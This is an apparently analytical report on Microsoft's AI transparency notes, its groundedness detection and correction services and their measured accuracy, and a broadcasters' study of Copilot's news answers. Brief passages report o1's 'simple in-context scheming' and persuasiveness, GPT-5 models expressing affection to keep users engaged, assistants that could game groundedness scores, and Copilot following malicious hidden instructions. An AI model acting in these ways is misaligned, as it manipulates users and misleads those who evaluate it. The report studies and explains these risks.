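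Customers can measure some of this themselves with an evaluation tool described in the Azure OpenAI note. The tool has nine types of test, one of which compares a model's answer with an expert's. Groundedness is not one of the nine, but customers can write their own criteria. Microsoft warns that poor reference answers will produce misleading results, so a small company without experts to write good ones may learn little from testing.

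In the same note, Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 poses a higher risk than earlier versions of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when it summarises. Microsoft gives no figures, but customers about to upgrade know to test for these two risks. The note does not compare models in this way on ungrounded answers.

### Persuasion, affection and flattery

The Azure OpenAI note and the two cards do not mention sycophancy or have an entry on one-sided answers. The closest warning is in the cards, where Microsoft says that outputs may be "incomplete" or "biased". A summary that leaves out a drug's side effects would be incomplete in this sense, but readers would have to make that connection themselves.

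Microsoft mentions persuasion once, in the Azure OpenAI note. It writes that the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model has shown improvements in persuasiveness and "simple in-context scheming". Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the model's developers or users want. Microsoft does not explain the term or describe what o1 did. It says only that such risks require refined methods for managing and monitoring systems, which gives a developer very little to act on.

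The note is much more useful on emotional influence. It warns that, in certain circumstances, the GPT-5 reasoning models may write as though they had feelings or a physical presence. They may also express affection, impersonate others or encourage a user to keep talking, and people may form social relationships with them as a result. Microsoft asks developers to add safeguards, tell users they are dealing with an AI system, and inform them of these psychological risks. Some of this behaviour is close to flattery, but the warning does not cover the plainer case of a model agreeing with a user who is wrong.

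In separate guidance on the same models, Microsoft lists manipulation and human-like behaviour among the challenges they raise and recommends the Transparency Note for more information. The note has a good paragraph on human-like behaviour but almost nothing on manipulation.

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses GPT-5 models, but its application card also omits the Azure OpenAI Transparency Note's warning about emotional influence. To find the warning, an employee would have to open the card, follow its link to the note, and look under the limitations of reasoning models.

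### Candour to buyers, silence to readers

Microsoft is fairly honest in these documents for a company describing its own product. It says publicly that its AI invents things, misreports its sources and may fail in ways that users won't notice, so a buyer who has read the documents can't claim that Microsoft hid these problems.

However, the person who reads an answer is often not the customer. Microsoft suggests, but does not require, that customers share the notes and cards with the people their systems affect. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its healthcare agent service, which customers use to build health chatbots, makes the customer "solely responsible" for informing end users that they are interacting with AI. Microsoft also declines to guarantee the accuracy of the service's output. A patient therefore depends on the hospital to disclose that the chatbot is AI and that its accuracy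 is not guaranteed. If the hospital doesn't, the patient may trust a made-up answer despite Microsoft's warning to the hospital about that risk.

Cowork's emails raise a similar problem. The 2026 report mentions a label that tells recipients AI was involved, but the Cowork card does not list it among its safeguards. The card is mainly for people who run or use Cowork, and recipients have little reason to look it up.

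There is little evidence on whether customers read the documents or build anything differently after reading them. Microsoft supported work at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers surveyed how AI builders, users and policymakers experience transparency and tested drafts of a guide with study groups. Microsoft says it used the insights in its own practices, but its report does not include the findings. A simple test would be to ask buyers who had read a card how often they expected the product to be wrong, then compare their answers with the measured rate. Microsoft already asks teams, under Goal T1, to check whether people can interpret a system's outputs, so checking the documentation too would not be a large step.

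Microsoft also describes the same product differently to different audiences. At the start of its consumer note, Microsoft says Copilot "helps you move from idea to finished work", and it adds that Cowork can "deliver completed to-dos". In the card for organisations, it tells people to treat the documents, emails and messages Cowork writes as drafts. Both can be true, since a user can check and finish a draft. But someone who reads only the opening of the consumer note will expect to do less checking than Microsoft thinks necessary.

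The documents also differ in how they assign responsibility. In the cards, Microsoft calls responsible AI a shared commitment between itself and its customers. *Get started with Cowork*, a Microsoft help page for consumers from August 2026, is blunter: "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." The short, clear warning around that line says that Copilot may make mistakes, misinterpret instructions or follow malicious hidden ones, and asks users to watch closely when money or personal information is involved. This warning probably helps an ordinary user more than a long application card does, because it is on the page that explains how to start. It also leaves that user with a responsibility that a large organisation would divide among administrators, trainers and reviewers.

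In the consumer note, Microsoft also states that it receives no commission or other payment for Copilot's product recommendations, except where identified. This lets users judge whether Microsoft has a financial reason to steer them towards a product.

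## How groundedness detection works and how accurate it is

Microsoft's customers can look for ungrounded content with two kinds of tools, which compare an application's answers with their sources but make mistakes. Groundedness detection checks answers one at a time, as users ask for them. Groundedness evaluators, which are part of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, score batches of answers during testing.

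### One request to the service

Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a developer guide for a 2024 version of the service, includes an example request. The source text is a post by a bank employee who is deciding whether to change jobs and says the bank pays her 10 an hour. A user asks how much she currently earns per hour at the bank, and the AI answers "12/hour".

Before showing that answer to the user, the developer's application sends the service:

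- the text to check, "12/hour"
- one or more grounding sources, in this case the post
- the user's question, which is optional
- the task, either question answering or summarisation
- the domain, either medical or generic
- a choice of whether to return an explanation, which Microsoft calls reasoning

The domain and task settings adjust the detector's sensitivity, though Microsoft doesn't specify by how much. The medical setting also covers scientific text. If the developer leaves the task blank, the service treats the text as a summary. That could matter for an answer like "12/hour", which means very little without the question.

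The service returns three main fields. `ungroundedDetected` is true or false, and here it is true. `ungroundedPercentage` is the share of the text that is ungrounded, given as a number between 0 and 1 despite its name. Here it is 1 because the whole answer is wrong. `ungroundedDetails` lists the ungrounded passages and, with reasoning switched on, also gives the position, length and reason for each.

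The share can mislead a careless developer because it measures how much of the text is ungrounded, regardless of how serious the errors are. A long summary of a patient's treatment that gives one dose incorrectly would have a share close to 0. A developer who blocks only answers with a share above 0.2 would let that error through.

Reasoning takes longer and costs extra. In the 2024 version, Microsoft also required customers to connect their own copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write the explanations. Microsoft recommends reasoning for development and debugging, and the faster mode without explanations for live applications, so a live application will usually receive flagged passages without the reasons they were flagged.

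The customer decides what happens next. The application could withhold the answer, send it to a member of staff, show it with a warning, or use the correction option to rewrite the flagged text.

### Entailed, refuted or neutral

When Microsoft launched the service in March 2024, it explained that some developers had been asking a general language model whether an answer was grounded. In its view this missed too many ungrounded claims. It therefore trained a custom model for natural language inference, a task in which software compares a claim with a text and chooses one of three labels. The bank employee's post can illustrate all three:

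- Entailed: the claim must be true if the post is. "She earns less than 12 an hour" is entailed.
- Refuted: the claim must be false if the post is true. The post gives her current hours as 40 a week, so it refutes "She works 20 hours a week at the bank".
- Neutral: the post leaves the question open. "She has two brothers" is neutral.

This requires more than matching words, because the question is about "she" while the post is written as "I", and the post contains several other figures for pay and hours that the software has to tell apart.

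The service's main result has only two values, so it has to combine two of the three labels. In Microsoft's examples, it flags both refuted and neutral claims. It flags "Kevin", which is refuted because the record has Jane, and "12/hour", for which the sample explanation ends with "It's neutral."

That explanation is odd because, according to the post, the bank pays her 10 an hour, which most people would say contradicts 12. The mistake is harmless here because the service flags the answer either way. But a developer who wanted to block contradictions and only add a warning to neutral claims could not safely rely on explanations like this one. GPT-4 Turbo writes the explanation, so it may not reflect how Microsoft's detection model reached its result.

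Neutral claims also explain why the service flags some true statements. In another of Microsoft's examples, a medical record says that doctors diagnosed Ms Johnson with Hodgkin's lymphoma, but the AI's summary says that she has been in hospital after a stroke. If she really did have a stroke, the summary would be true, but the service should still flag it because the record neither mentions a stroke nor rules one out. To avoid the flag, the customer would have to add a document that mentions the stroke, since better detection software would still flag the claim.

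Flagging anything that isn't in the source is right for a hospital, since a doctor who reads a summary of a record expects everything in it to come from the record. It is less helpful when an assistant adds common knowledge. If the source says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and the assistant adds that Warsaw is in Poland, a strict checker should flag the addition, although few readers would object to it.

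Researchers make a similar distinction between kinds of ungrounded content. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset of errors that language models made while answering questions, summarising news and turning data into text. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source (roughly, refuted claims) from baseless information (roughly, neutral claims), and divides each kind into evident and subtle cases.

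### What the service can check

Microsoft supports groundedness detection only in English. The service doesn't reject text in other languages, so a developer who submits a French answer will still get a result, though probably a less accurate one. The English-only limit is easy to miss because Microsoft's 2024 catalogue entry for the wider product, *Azure AI Content Safety*, advertises support for more than 100 languages.

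Requests are also limited in length. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which seems to date from 2024, lists limits per request of 55,000 characters (roughly 9,000 words) for grounding sources and 7,500 characters (roughly 1,200 words) for the answer and question. According to the current documentation, the maximum text length depends on the mode. A customer with a longer document can send only the relevant passages or split the document across several requests, but a claim that page 80 supports will look ungrounded in a request that contains only the first 40 pages.

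The same overview lists a limit of 50 groundedness requests every ten seconds, compared with 1,000 for ordinary text moderation, though customers can request a higher limit. The feature is available only in certain Azure regions, which may rule it out for an organisation that has to keep its data in a particular country.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still considers groundedness detection a preview. The 2024 documents label it as one. The current documentation applies that label to correction but no longer to detection, which suggests that detection is now generally available. In January, however, Microsoft employee Virgili (2026) reported in *Issue in Azure Content Safety Studio* that Microsoft's portal still labelled detection a private preview, while the linked sign-up form described all the content safety features as in public preview. Microsoft also still lists Groundedness Pro, an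 evaluator that runs on the same service, as a preview.

### Scoring answers during testing

The detection service can filter out a bad answer before the user sees it. An evaluator helps a team find out how often its application gives bad answers. The team prepares a set of questions, collects the application's answers and the documents it retrieved, and scores them. If too many answers fail, the team can change the application's instructions, documents or search before release.

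Microsoft offers two groundedness evaluators in Foundry. Groundedness uses a general language model, chosen by the customer, to score each answer from 1 to 5. By default, a score of 3 or more passes. Groundedness Pro uses Azure AI Content Safety and returns true or false.

Microsoft has published a version of the scoring instructions for Groundedness in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, part of a software library for developers who use its .NET platform. The judge model must reason step by step, give a short explanation and then choose a whole number. It gets one of two scales, depending on whether the developer supplies the user's question:

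| Score | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the source | Unrelated to the question or the source |
| 2 | Contradicts or misrepresents the source | On the right topic but does not answer the question |
| 3 | Accurate, with unsupported additions | Tries to answer but contains incorrect information |
| 4 | Leaves out essential details | Correct but incomplete |
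| 5 | Fully supported and complete | Fully correct and complete |

These scales measure more than whether the source supports the answer. An answer that leaves something out loses a point even if every word is supported. When the question is supplied, a fully supported answer can score 2 because it does not answer the question.

The treatment of contradictions is worse. When the question isn't included, an answer that says profits fell by 20% scores 2 if the source says they rose by 20%. When the question is included, the instructions assign a 3 to an answer that says a recipe needs three eggs when the source says two. They also assign a 3 to an answer that gives the wrong month for a festival and calls its international musicians local.

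If Foundry's judge follows the same instructions, all of these answers to questions would pass at the default threshold of 3. Microsoft recommends supplying the question because it makes the scores more accurate, so a team that follows this advice and keeps the default threshold could pass answers that contradict their sources. Raising the threshold to 4 would fail those answers, and setting it to 5 would also fail incomplete ones.

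The instructions don't explain how to score an assistant that says the source doesn't contain the answer. This is often the most honest reply, but it doesn't answer the question, so a judge could reasonably give it a 1 or a 2. A team trying to raise its average score might then discourage its assistant from saying so. Teams can deal with this themselves, since Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes the judge's instructions as open source and invites customers to change the definition of groundedness.

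Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge, so two teams testing the same application with the same questions may report different scores if they use different judges. Microsoft tuned the .NET instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and warns that results can be especially poor with smaller models.

Groundedness Pro is stricter, because it should return true only when the source supports everything in the answer. According to *GroundednessProEvaluator.cs*, from the same .NET library, Microsoft expects its specially trained model to be more accurate than a general one. The evaluator ignores images, according to the code comments, and checks only the last turn of a conversation. If a chatbot invents a refund policy in its second reply and thanks the customer in its third and last, the evaluator won't check the invented policy when a team submits the whole conversation.

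Other companies' tools use different scales. *GSAR* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, describes several of them. RAGAS splits an answer into separate statements and calculates the fraction that the source supports, while a model from Vectara gives only a yes or no. If an answer makes ten statements and the source supports nine, RAGAS should return 0.9 and Groundedness Pro should return false, while Microsoft's judge would probably give the answer a 3 and let it pass. A company that reports "90% groundedness" needs to explain which measure it used.

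### A release that depends on the score

Microsoft's marketing organisation runs the Ask Microsoft web agent, a website assistant that answers customers' questions about product support, selection, pricing and licensing. Several specialised agents, each covering products such as Azure or Microsoft 365, work together to produce the answers. The teams use Foundry's tools to test groundedness and evaluate safety, and according to Microsoft they halt deployment if the results miss the "quality bars".

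This gives the test consequences that a score on a dashboard might not have. How much it protects customers depends on details Microsoft hasn't published, including the required scores, which evaluator the teams use and how many questions they test. If they used the 1–5 evaluator with the default threshold, and its judge followed the .NET instructions, an answer with the wrong price could pass. The teams may well use stricter settings, but outsiders can't check. Since AI judges can be unreliable, a high score from one is weaker evidence than the same score from careful human reviewers.

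A release test also can't catch a bad answer to a question that nobody thought to include. For live use, Microsoft describes links to the source material, monitoring of errors and user feedback, and a way to reach a human, but does not mention running groundedness detection on each answer. It reports that the agent has reduced the number of chats that need human support and increased product sign-ups, but gives no groundedness scores from before or after release.

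### Misses and false alarms

A detector can fail by missing an ungrounded claim or by flagging a grounded one. Recall is the share of ungrounded claims it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Customers need to know both, because a detector that flagged every claim would have perfect recall but be useless.

In an illustrative example, an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are ungrounded. The detector catches 80% of the ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 5% of the grounded ones. These figures don't describe Microsoft's service.

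| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grounded claims | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

The detector misses 10 ungrounded claims, and only about 46% of its flags are right. This seems strange for a detector that is wrong about only 5% of grounded claims, but there are 19 times as many grounded claims as ungrounded ones. The general formula is

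precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of claims that are ungrounded, r is recall, and f is the share of grounded claims that the detector wrongly flags.

Precision therefore depends on how often the AI system makes ungrounded claims, as well as on the detector. If 250 of the 1,000 claims were ungrounded, the same detector would catch 200 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others, so 84% of its flags would be right. Test sets often contain a high proportion of errors because researchers need enough of them to study. A detector that is precise in such a test can produce mostly false alarms in an application that rarely makes ungrounded claims.

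The detector can still be useful. In the example, 5% of all claims are ungrounded, compared with about 1.1% of the claims it doesn't flag. Whether this justifies the false alarms depends on what the application does with flagged claims. Deleting them all would remove about 48 grounded claims along with 40 ungrounded ones. A hospital might accept that for drug doses, while a shop might prefer to have someone review the flagged claims. Because more than half the flags are wrong, staff may also start to ignore them.

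### Measured accuracy

Microsoft does not appear to have published the recall or precision of its detection service. At the 2024 launch, it criticised the recall of general language models without giving a figure for its own service. Microsoft describes the models as state of the art in its catalogue entry, and on a current product page, *Foundry Safety*, it promises to identify and correct hallucinations and ensure that outputs are reliable. A buyer can't tell from these claims how many errors the service would miss.

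The only public outside test of the Azure service seems to be Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, an undated blog post by a software vendor. Shelf took 1,000 questions with their answers and source passages from an existing dataset. It shuffled the answers among 250 of the questions so that each got another question's answer, left the other 750 unchanged, and ran all 1,000 through the service.

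The service flagged 88 of the 250 shuffled answers, a recall of 35%. It also flagged 33 of the 750 original answers, or 4.4%, so its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was about 73%. The F1 score combines recall and precision into a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when both are high. Shelf calculated an F1 of 0.474, only a little better than the 0.40 that flagging every answer in this test would have scored.

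If these rates held in the example above, the service would catch about 18 of the 50 ungrounded claims and wrongly flag about 42 grounded ones, so only around 30% of its flags would be right. Of the claims it didn't flag, 3.4% would be ungrounded, not much better than the original 5%.

This test may not reflect how accurate the current service is. Microsoft may have changed its model since the test. People wrote the questions to defeat older question-answering software, so they are harder than most customers' questions. Shelf doesn't report whether it selected the question-answering task or sent the service the questions. If it used the default setting, the service would have checked short phrases as though they were summaries. The shuffling is a minor problem, since it would leave only about one answer in its original place on average.

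Shelf's comparison of Azure with other detectors is less reliable than its test of Azure itself. Shelf compares Azure's score of 0.474 with 0.634 for GPT-4 and 0.787 for a specially trained Llama model, but those last two scores come from RAGTruth, a different dataset with different errors. A fair comparison would test all the detectors on the same examples.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors made on purpose, as Shelf's were, can be much easier to detect than real ones. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, uses errors that three language models made naturally, and human annotators checked each sentence of the models' answers against its source. A detector the researchers trained achieved an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset whose errors came from instructing a model to hallucinate, but the same approach achieved only 0.66 to 0.69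 on naturally occurring errors. Shelf's result is therefore more worrying than it first seems, because the Azure service did badly even on artificial errors.

Chen and colleagues also argue that long sources make detection harder, and that few benchmarks include them. Sources average about 1,300 characters in RAGTruth's question-answering set and about 9,300 in TRIVIA+, while Microsoft's service accepts up to 55,000, according to its overview. The service may therefore work less well on long contracts than it did in a customer's tests on short help articles.

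In Chen and colleagues' tests, asking a general language model to judge an answer was competitive with more specialised methods. This weakens Microsoft's original argument for a custom model, though general models have improved a lot since 2024. A custom model may still be faster or cheaper.

Real systems can have high recall but low precision. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that first picks out suspicious answers and then checks their claims. The claim checker had a recall of 86% but a precision of only 40%, so most of the claims it flagged were supported. The first step also missed 203 answers in which human annotators had found errors, so the claim checker did not run on them.

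Newer methods are designed to check groundedness accurately with less computation. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, note that simple checks of the wording miss fabrications that paraphrase the source, while comparing several answers from the model takes more computation. In their method, a second language model reads the source, the question and the answer once, without generating text. A simple statistical classifier then checks that model's internal activity for signs of ungrounded content.

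One such classifier worked on answers from six models. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the classifier's score by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a classifier would suit a service like Microsoft's, whose customers use many models and often can't access their internals.

Customers who want to know how well the Azure service works on their own documents will have to test it themselves. They need to check a random sample of the answers it passes as well as those it flags, because reviewing only flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the ungrounded answers it missed.

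## Correcting ungrounded text automatically

Groundedness detection leaves the customer to decide what to do with a flagged answer. On 24 September 2024, Microsoft announced a correction option that rewrites the flagged text. katelynrothney (2024) explained in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry blog, that customers had been asking what they could do with such answers besides block them. Cutting out only the flagged words can leave text that makes no sense. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to offer correction, because worries about hallucination had held back the use of AI in medicine and the release of assistants to the public, and the company expected correction to help with both.

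### How the service rewrites a sentence

The developer has to switch correction on. When the detector flags a sentence, the service sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the grounding source. If the sentence is unrelated to the source, the service may delete the whole sentence. If some of its content comes from the source, the model rewrites the sentence to agree with the source. All of this happens before the user sees the answer.

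Accounts from the launch differ on which model does the rewriting. The Decoder reported that a smaller model did it, while a Microsoft spokesman mentioned both small and large models, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new Correction tool to address AI hallucinations*. According to the developer guide, in November 2024 Microsoft required customers to connect their own copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in either its May or August 2024 version. Most likely, Microsoft's own model finds the problem and the customer's OpenAI model rewrites the text. This takes longer and costs the customer extra.

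The customer's application receives the usual detection results, including the flagged passage, and a new field with the corrected text. The guide lists no field showing whether the model rewrote a sentence or dropped it, or which part of the source it relied on.

Contradictions are easy to correct because the source contains the replacement. If the record has Jane and the summary has Kevin, the model only needs to change the name. Claims that the source neither supports nor rules out are harder to handle, such as the stroke in the summary of Ms Johnson's medical record. The record is about her, so Microsoft's rule seems to call for a rewrite, and the model would probably replace the stroke with her lymphoma. The new sentence would match the record but make a different claim, and if Ms Johnson did have a stroke, her doctor would no longer read about it in the summary.

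### SuperWidget in both directions

In one of Microsoft's examples, an AI summarises a company's internal document and writes "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1", but the document gives the version as 2.2. The detector finds the conflict, the rewriting model changes the number to 2.2, and the application receives the corrected sentence. That sentence is true if 2.2 really is the latest version.

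But this process doesn't depend on which version the company actually sells. Suppose the company has since released 2.3 and nobody has updated the document. The AI might answer 2.3, perhaps because the user mentioned the new release earlier in the conversation. The detector should flag 2.3 for the same reason it flagged 2.1, and the model will then change it to 2.2.

| Actual latest version | Version in the document | AI's first answer | Corrected answer | Effect |
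|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | A false statement becomes true |
| 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | A true statement becomes false |
| 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | One false statement replaces another |

Detection alone would also flag the true answer in the second row, but an employee who looked into the flag might notice that the document was out of date. If the application blocked the answer, the user would get no answer instead of a false one. Correction gives the user a wrong answer, and nobody learns that the document needs updating unless somebody reads the logs.

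Correcting answers that contradict their source makes them more accurate overall only if the source is right more often than the AI in such cases. That is very likely for a shop's current price list, since a language model has little chance of guessing the prices. It is less likely for a web page that nobody has edited for two years, especially if the assistant can also search for newer information. A better rewriting model wouldn't help there, because it would only copy the outdated page more reliably.

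Microsoft advises customers to use internal release notes or official product documentation as the source for version numbers, and the most recent sources they can find for finance. It doesn't explain which source the service follows when two supplied by a customer disagree.

Another of Microsoft's examples corrects a number but drops its date. A user asks a customer support chatbot for the current interest rate, and the AI answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft gives the expected correction as "The interest rate is 4.5%." The source does not strictly support that sentence, because it gives the rate for July 2024 and the user asked for the current rate. The example was still in the documentation in May 2026, when the figure was almost two years old, and a customer who received that answer could not have known how old it was. "As of July 2024,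 the rate was 4.5%" would have been grounded and honest.

### Criticism at launch

Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, told TechCrunch that removing hallucinations from generative AI is like removing hydrogen from water, because hallucinations are part of how the technology works. Keyes expected the correction feature to solve some problems and create others.

Correction does not try to stop the first model from making things up, so it could work even if Keyes is right about that. But the rewriting model is also a generative language model, so it can make things up too. The detector also makes mistakes. In Shelf's test, it flagged 33 unaltered answers, and with correction switched on, each would have gone to the rewriting model. Microsoft doesn't describe what that model does if it finds that the source already supports the sentence. Ideally, it would preserve the sentence's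 meaning.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the detector caught 40 of the 50 ungrounded ones and wrongly flagged about 48 others. Suppose the rewriting model repairs 36 of the 40 but makes 5 of the 48 ungrounded. That would leave 19 ungrounded claims: 10 the detector missed, 4 the model failed to repair, and 5 it introduced. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how correction can repair most ungrounded claims while spoiling some that were grounded.

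Critics also warned that the tool could give people a false sense of security and lead them to believe wrong answers. This is plausible because correction removes errors that are easy for software to detect, and people who rarely see obvious mistakes have less reason to check for subtle ones. Neither Windows Central nor The Decoder, which raised the same concern, cites any test of whether people trust corrected answers more.

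Overconfidence would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit in this example. If readers stopped checking altogether, they would miss all 19 remaining errors. That would be worse than having no correction only if they had previously caught more than 31 of the 50 errors themselves. Few people check a chatbot that carefully, but a doctor reading the summary of a patient's record might, and Microsoft promoted the feature for medicine, among other fields.

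According to Windows Central, Microsoft's spokesman conceded that correction would not solve AI's accuracy problems, but said it would align AI's output with the grounding documents. He also said it would help developers reduce "user dissatisfaction and potential reputational risks".

This is a fair description of the feature, but it does not match Microsoft's product page, which still promised reliable outputs in November 2026. The name "correction" could also mislead, because most people would expect the feature to turn false statements into true ones. "Alignment with the source" would have been more accurate.

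### What the reader doesn't see

By default, the reader of a corrected answer cannot know that the AI first wrote something else, and the documentation does not ask developers to tell them. katelynrothney presents rewriting the answer before the user can see the original as an advantage.

One can reasonably defend showing only the corrected text. Nobody thinks a letter is dishonest because the writer fixed a wrong date before posting it. Showing the original could also do harm, since a nurse who reads both "Kevin" and "Jane" may remember the wrong one. If the corrected sentence is true, it doesn't give the reader a false belief about the patient.

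The reader may still be wrong about how reliable the assistant is. An answer with three rewritten sentences looks just like one that was right the first time, but it is probably less reliable, because an AI that made three detectable errors may well have made others that the detector missed. At the recall Shelf measured, the detector would miss almost two errors for each one it caught. A reader deciding whether to open the source document would want to know about the rewrites.

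Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Some philosophers count keeping people from learning something true as deception. A developer who hid the rewrites to make an assistant look more reliable would come close to that, but one who just used the default settings would not have intended to mislead anyone.

Microsoft's closest advice is in its Transparency Note for Azure AI Content Safety. In the November 2024 text, Microsoft told customers that some end users might want to know how an application moderates content, and asked customers to explain clearly why it might flag or remove something. Developers could apply this advice to corrected answers, but the note was about hateful, sexual and violent content and did not mention groundedness or correction, although both were already available in preview. Goal T2 of the Standard calls for an update whenever a service's functions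 change. The features' preview status may explain the omission.

The note also recommends using the service to support human judgement rather than to fully automate a process. But Microsoft's documentation for correction lists less manual review as one of the benefits.

Since the application receives both versions, a developer could easily disclose the correction by adding a line such as "We changed one figure in this answer to match the product guide, last updated in March." The reader would then know which document to check and how old it is. In the reversed SuperWidget case, a user who knew about version 2.3 would have seen that the guide was out of date. A vaguer label such as "checked and corrected" could do more harm than good by making people more confident without giving them anything to check.

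Developers also have reasons to keep the original text. *VeriTrail*, a paper on Microsoft's research site, deals with systems that write in several steps, for example by summarising each chapter of a report and then summarising the summaries. It argues that tracing where hallucinations probably entered such a system is as important as finding them in the final output. If the error was in a chapter summary, correcting only the final text would leave it there for the next answer that uses that summary. Similarly, if a chatbot's developer shows the user the corrected reply but keeps the original in the conversation history, the model may repeat the mistake in its next reply.

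### The feature in late 2026

Correction was still in preview in May 2026, 20 months after Microsoft announced it. Microsoft was still advertising it in November, so it has presumably not been withdrawn, but it is unclear which model now rewrites the text. In June Microsoft listed both supported versions of GPT-4o for retirement on 1 October 2026 and suggested GPT-5.1 as their replacement. An apparently older Chinese version of the developer guide, Microsoft's *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, names GPT-4 Turbo as the rewriting model, so Microsoft seems to have changed models at least once before and may have done so again.

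Correction is also missing from the guardrails built into Foundry, the safety controls that customers can apply to a model without writing their own checks. As of June 2026, a guardrail that found a problem could either add a note to the output for the application to read, or add the note and block the output. Developers who want the text rewritten have to call the separate detection service. The groundedness control is itself a preview, and although customers can add it to an agent's guardrail, Foundry won't run it.

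There is little public evidence on the quality of corrected text. The Decoder reported that, in the best cases, 0.1% to 1% of the targeted inconsistencies remained after correction. It did not give a source for the figure or say who measured it or how, and it cautioned that the figure did not mean that 99% of the content was free of errors.

The figure probably covers only the errors that the detector had caught. If the detector catches a share r of all ungrounded claims and the rewriting model repairs a share c of those, the share that remains is

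1 − r × c

Even with perfect rewriting, the detector would have to catch at least 99% of ungrounded claims for only 1% to remain, and at Shelf's measured recall of 35%, about 65% would remain. If the testers counted the remaining errors by running the corrected text through the same detector, a low figure would mean only that the text passed the check, and the detector could miss the same kinds of errors both times.

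A customer can learn more by running its own small test. It could take a few hundred answers that its staff have already checked against the sources, some good and some bad, and run them through the service with correction switched on. Staff would then compare each answer before and after to see which bad answers the service repaired and which good ones it made worse. The sample should also include some answers that are true but rely on information newer than the source, since these are the answers correction is most likely to make false.

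## Copilot tested on news questions by public broadcasters

Microsoft's customers can test the applications they build, but users of the free version of Copilot have to rely on tests by outsiders. One of the largest came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) compares Copilot with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search.

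### How journalists graded the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked each assistant the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers took the questions from real searches and did not pick them to provoke errors. Before each question, the broadcasters added a request to use their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how the assistants used it. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

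The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the facts are right and any quotations match their source.
- Sourcing: whether the sources that the assistant cites support its claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether the reader can tell one from the other.
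- Editorialisation: whether the assistant adds a judgement of its own and makes it look like the broadcaster's.
- Context: whether a non-expert gets enough information and enough of the relevant viewpoints to understand the answer.

On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was one that "could materially mislead the reader". This criterion comes closer to measuring deception than most software tests do, because it concerns what a reader would come to believe. However, the journalists estimated the effect on readers without testing it.

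### Copilot's results

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues appeared in 37% of Copilot's answers, 36% of ChatGPT's, 30% of Perplexity's, and 76% of Gemini's.

| Significant issues with | All four assistants | Copilot | Would comparing the answer with its source reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–20% | Only if the source is right |
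| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | Yes |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 6% | Sometimes |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 3% | Usually |
| Context | 14% | 23% | No |

Copilot's accuracy figure is a range because the EBU's counts list factual errors and misquotations separately, and some answers may have had both.

Copilot tied with Perplexity for the best result on sourcing but had the worst on context. Counting less serious issues, about 60% of its answers left out something the journalists thought a reader needed. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

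Copilot's short answers may also partly explain its good sourcing result, since an assistant that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to make an unsupported one. Copilot also used the fewest direct quotations and had the lowest rate of significant errors in them, at 4%. A company that judged its assistant mainly on groundedness could therefore improve the score by having the assistant make fewer claims.

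### What a groundedness check would catch

The sourcing criterion is nearly the same as groundedness, so a tool like Microsoft's should flag a claim that the cited article doesn't contain.

The journalists were stricter than the tool in one respect, because they followed the links a reader would see instead of relying on text from a developer. Copilot gave both the Belgian broadcaster RTBF and Norway's NRK links to pages that did not exist. An answer could match an article Copilot had retrieved and still include a dead link. The journalists' approach suits news readers better, since they have only the link.

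Some of the accuracy problems were also grounding failures. Of the 124 Copilot answers with significant factual errors, 77 misreported material from the broadcaster that was grading them. The other errors had various causes, including outdated sources.

Significant issues appeared in 37% of Copilot's answers, but significant sourcing issues appeared in only 15%, so more than a fifth of the answers had only other kinds of significant issues. A groundedness check would catch some of these, such as misreported articles, but not missing context, because an answer can leave out important facts and still be supported by its sources.

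### Four Copilot answers

On 30 May 2025, when Leo XIV was pope, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis, and then that he had died on 21 April. It linked both statements to the Dutch Wikipedia page about Francis.

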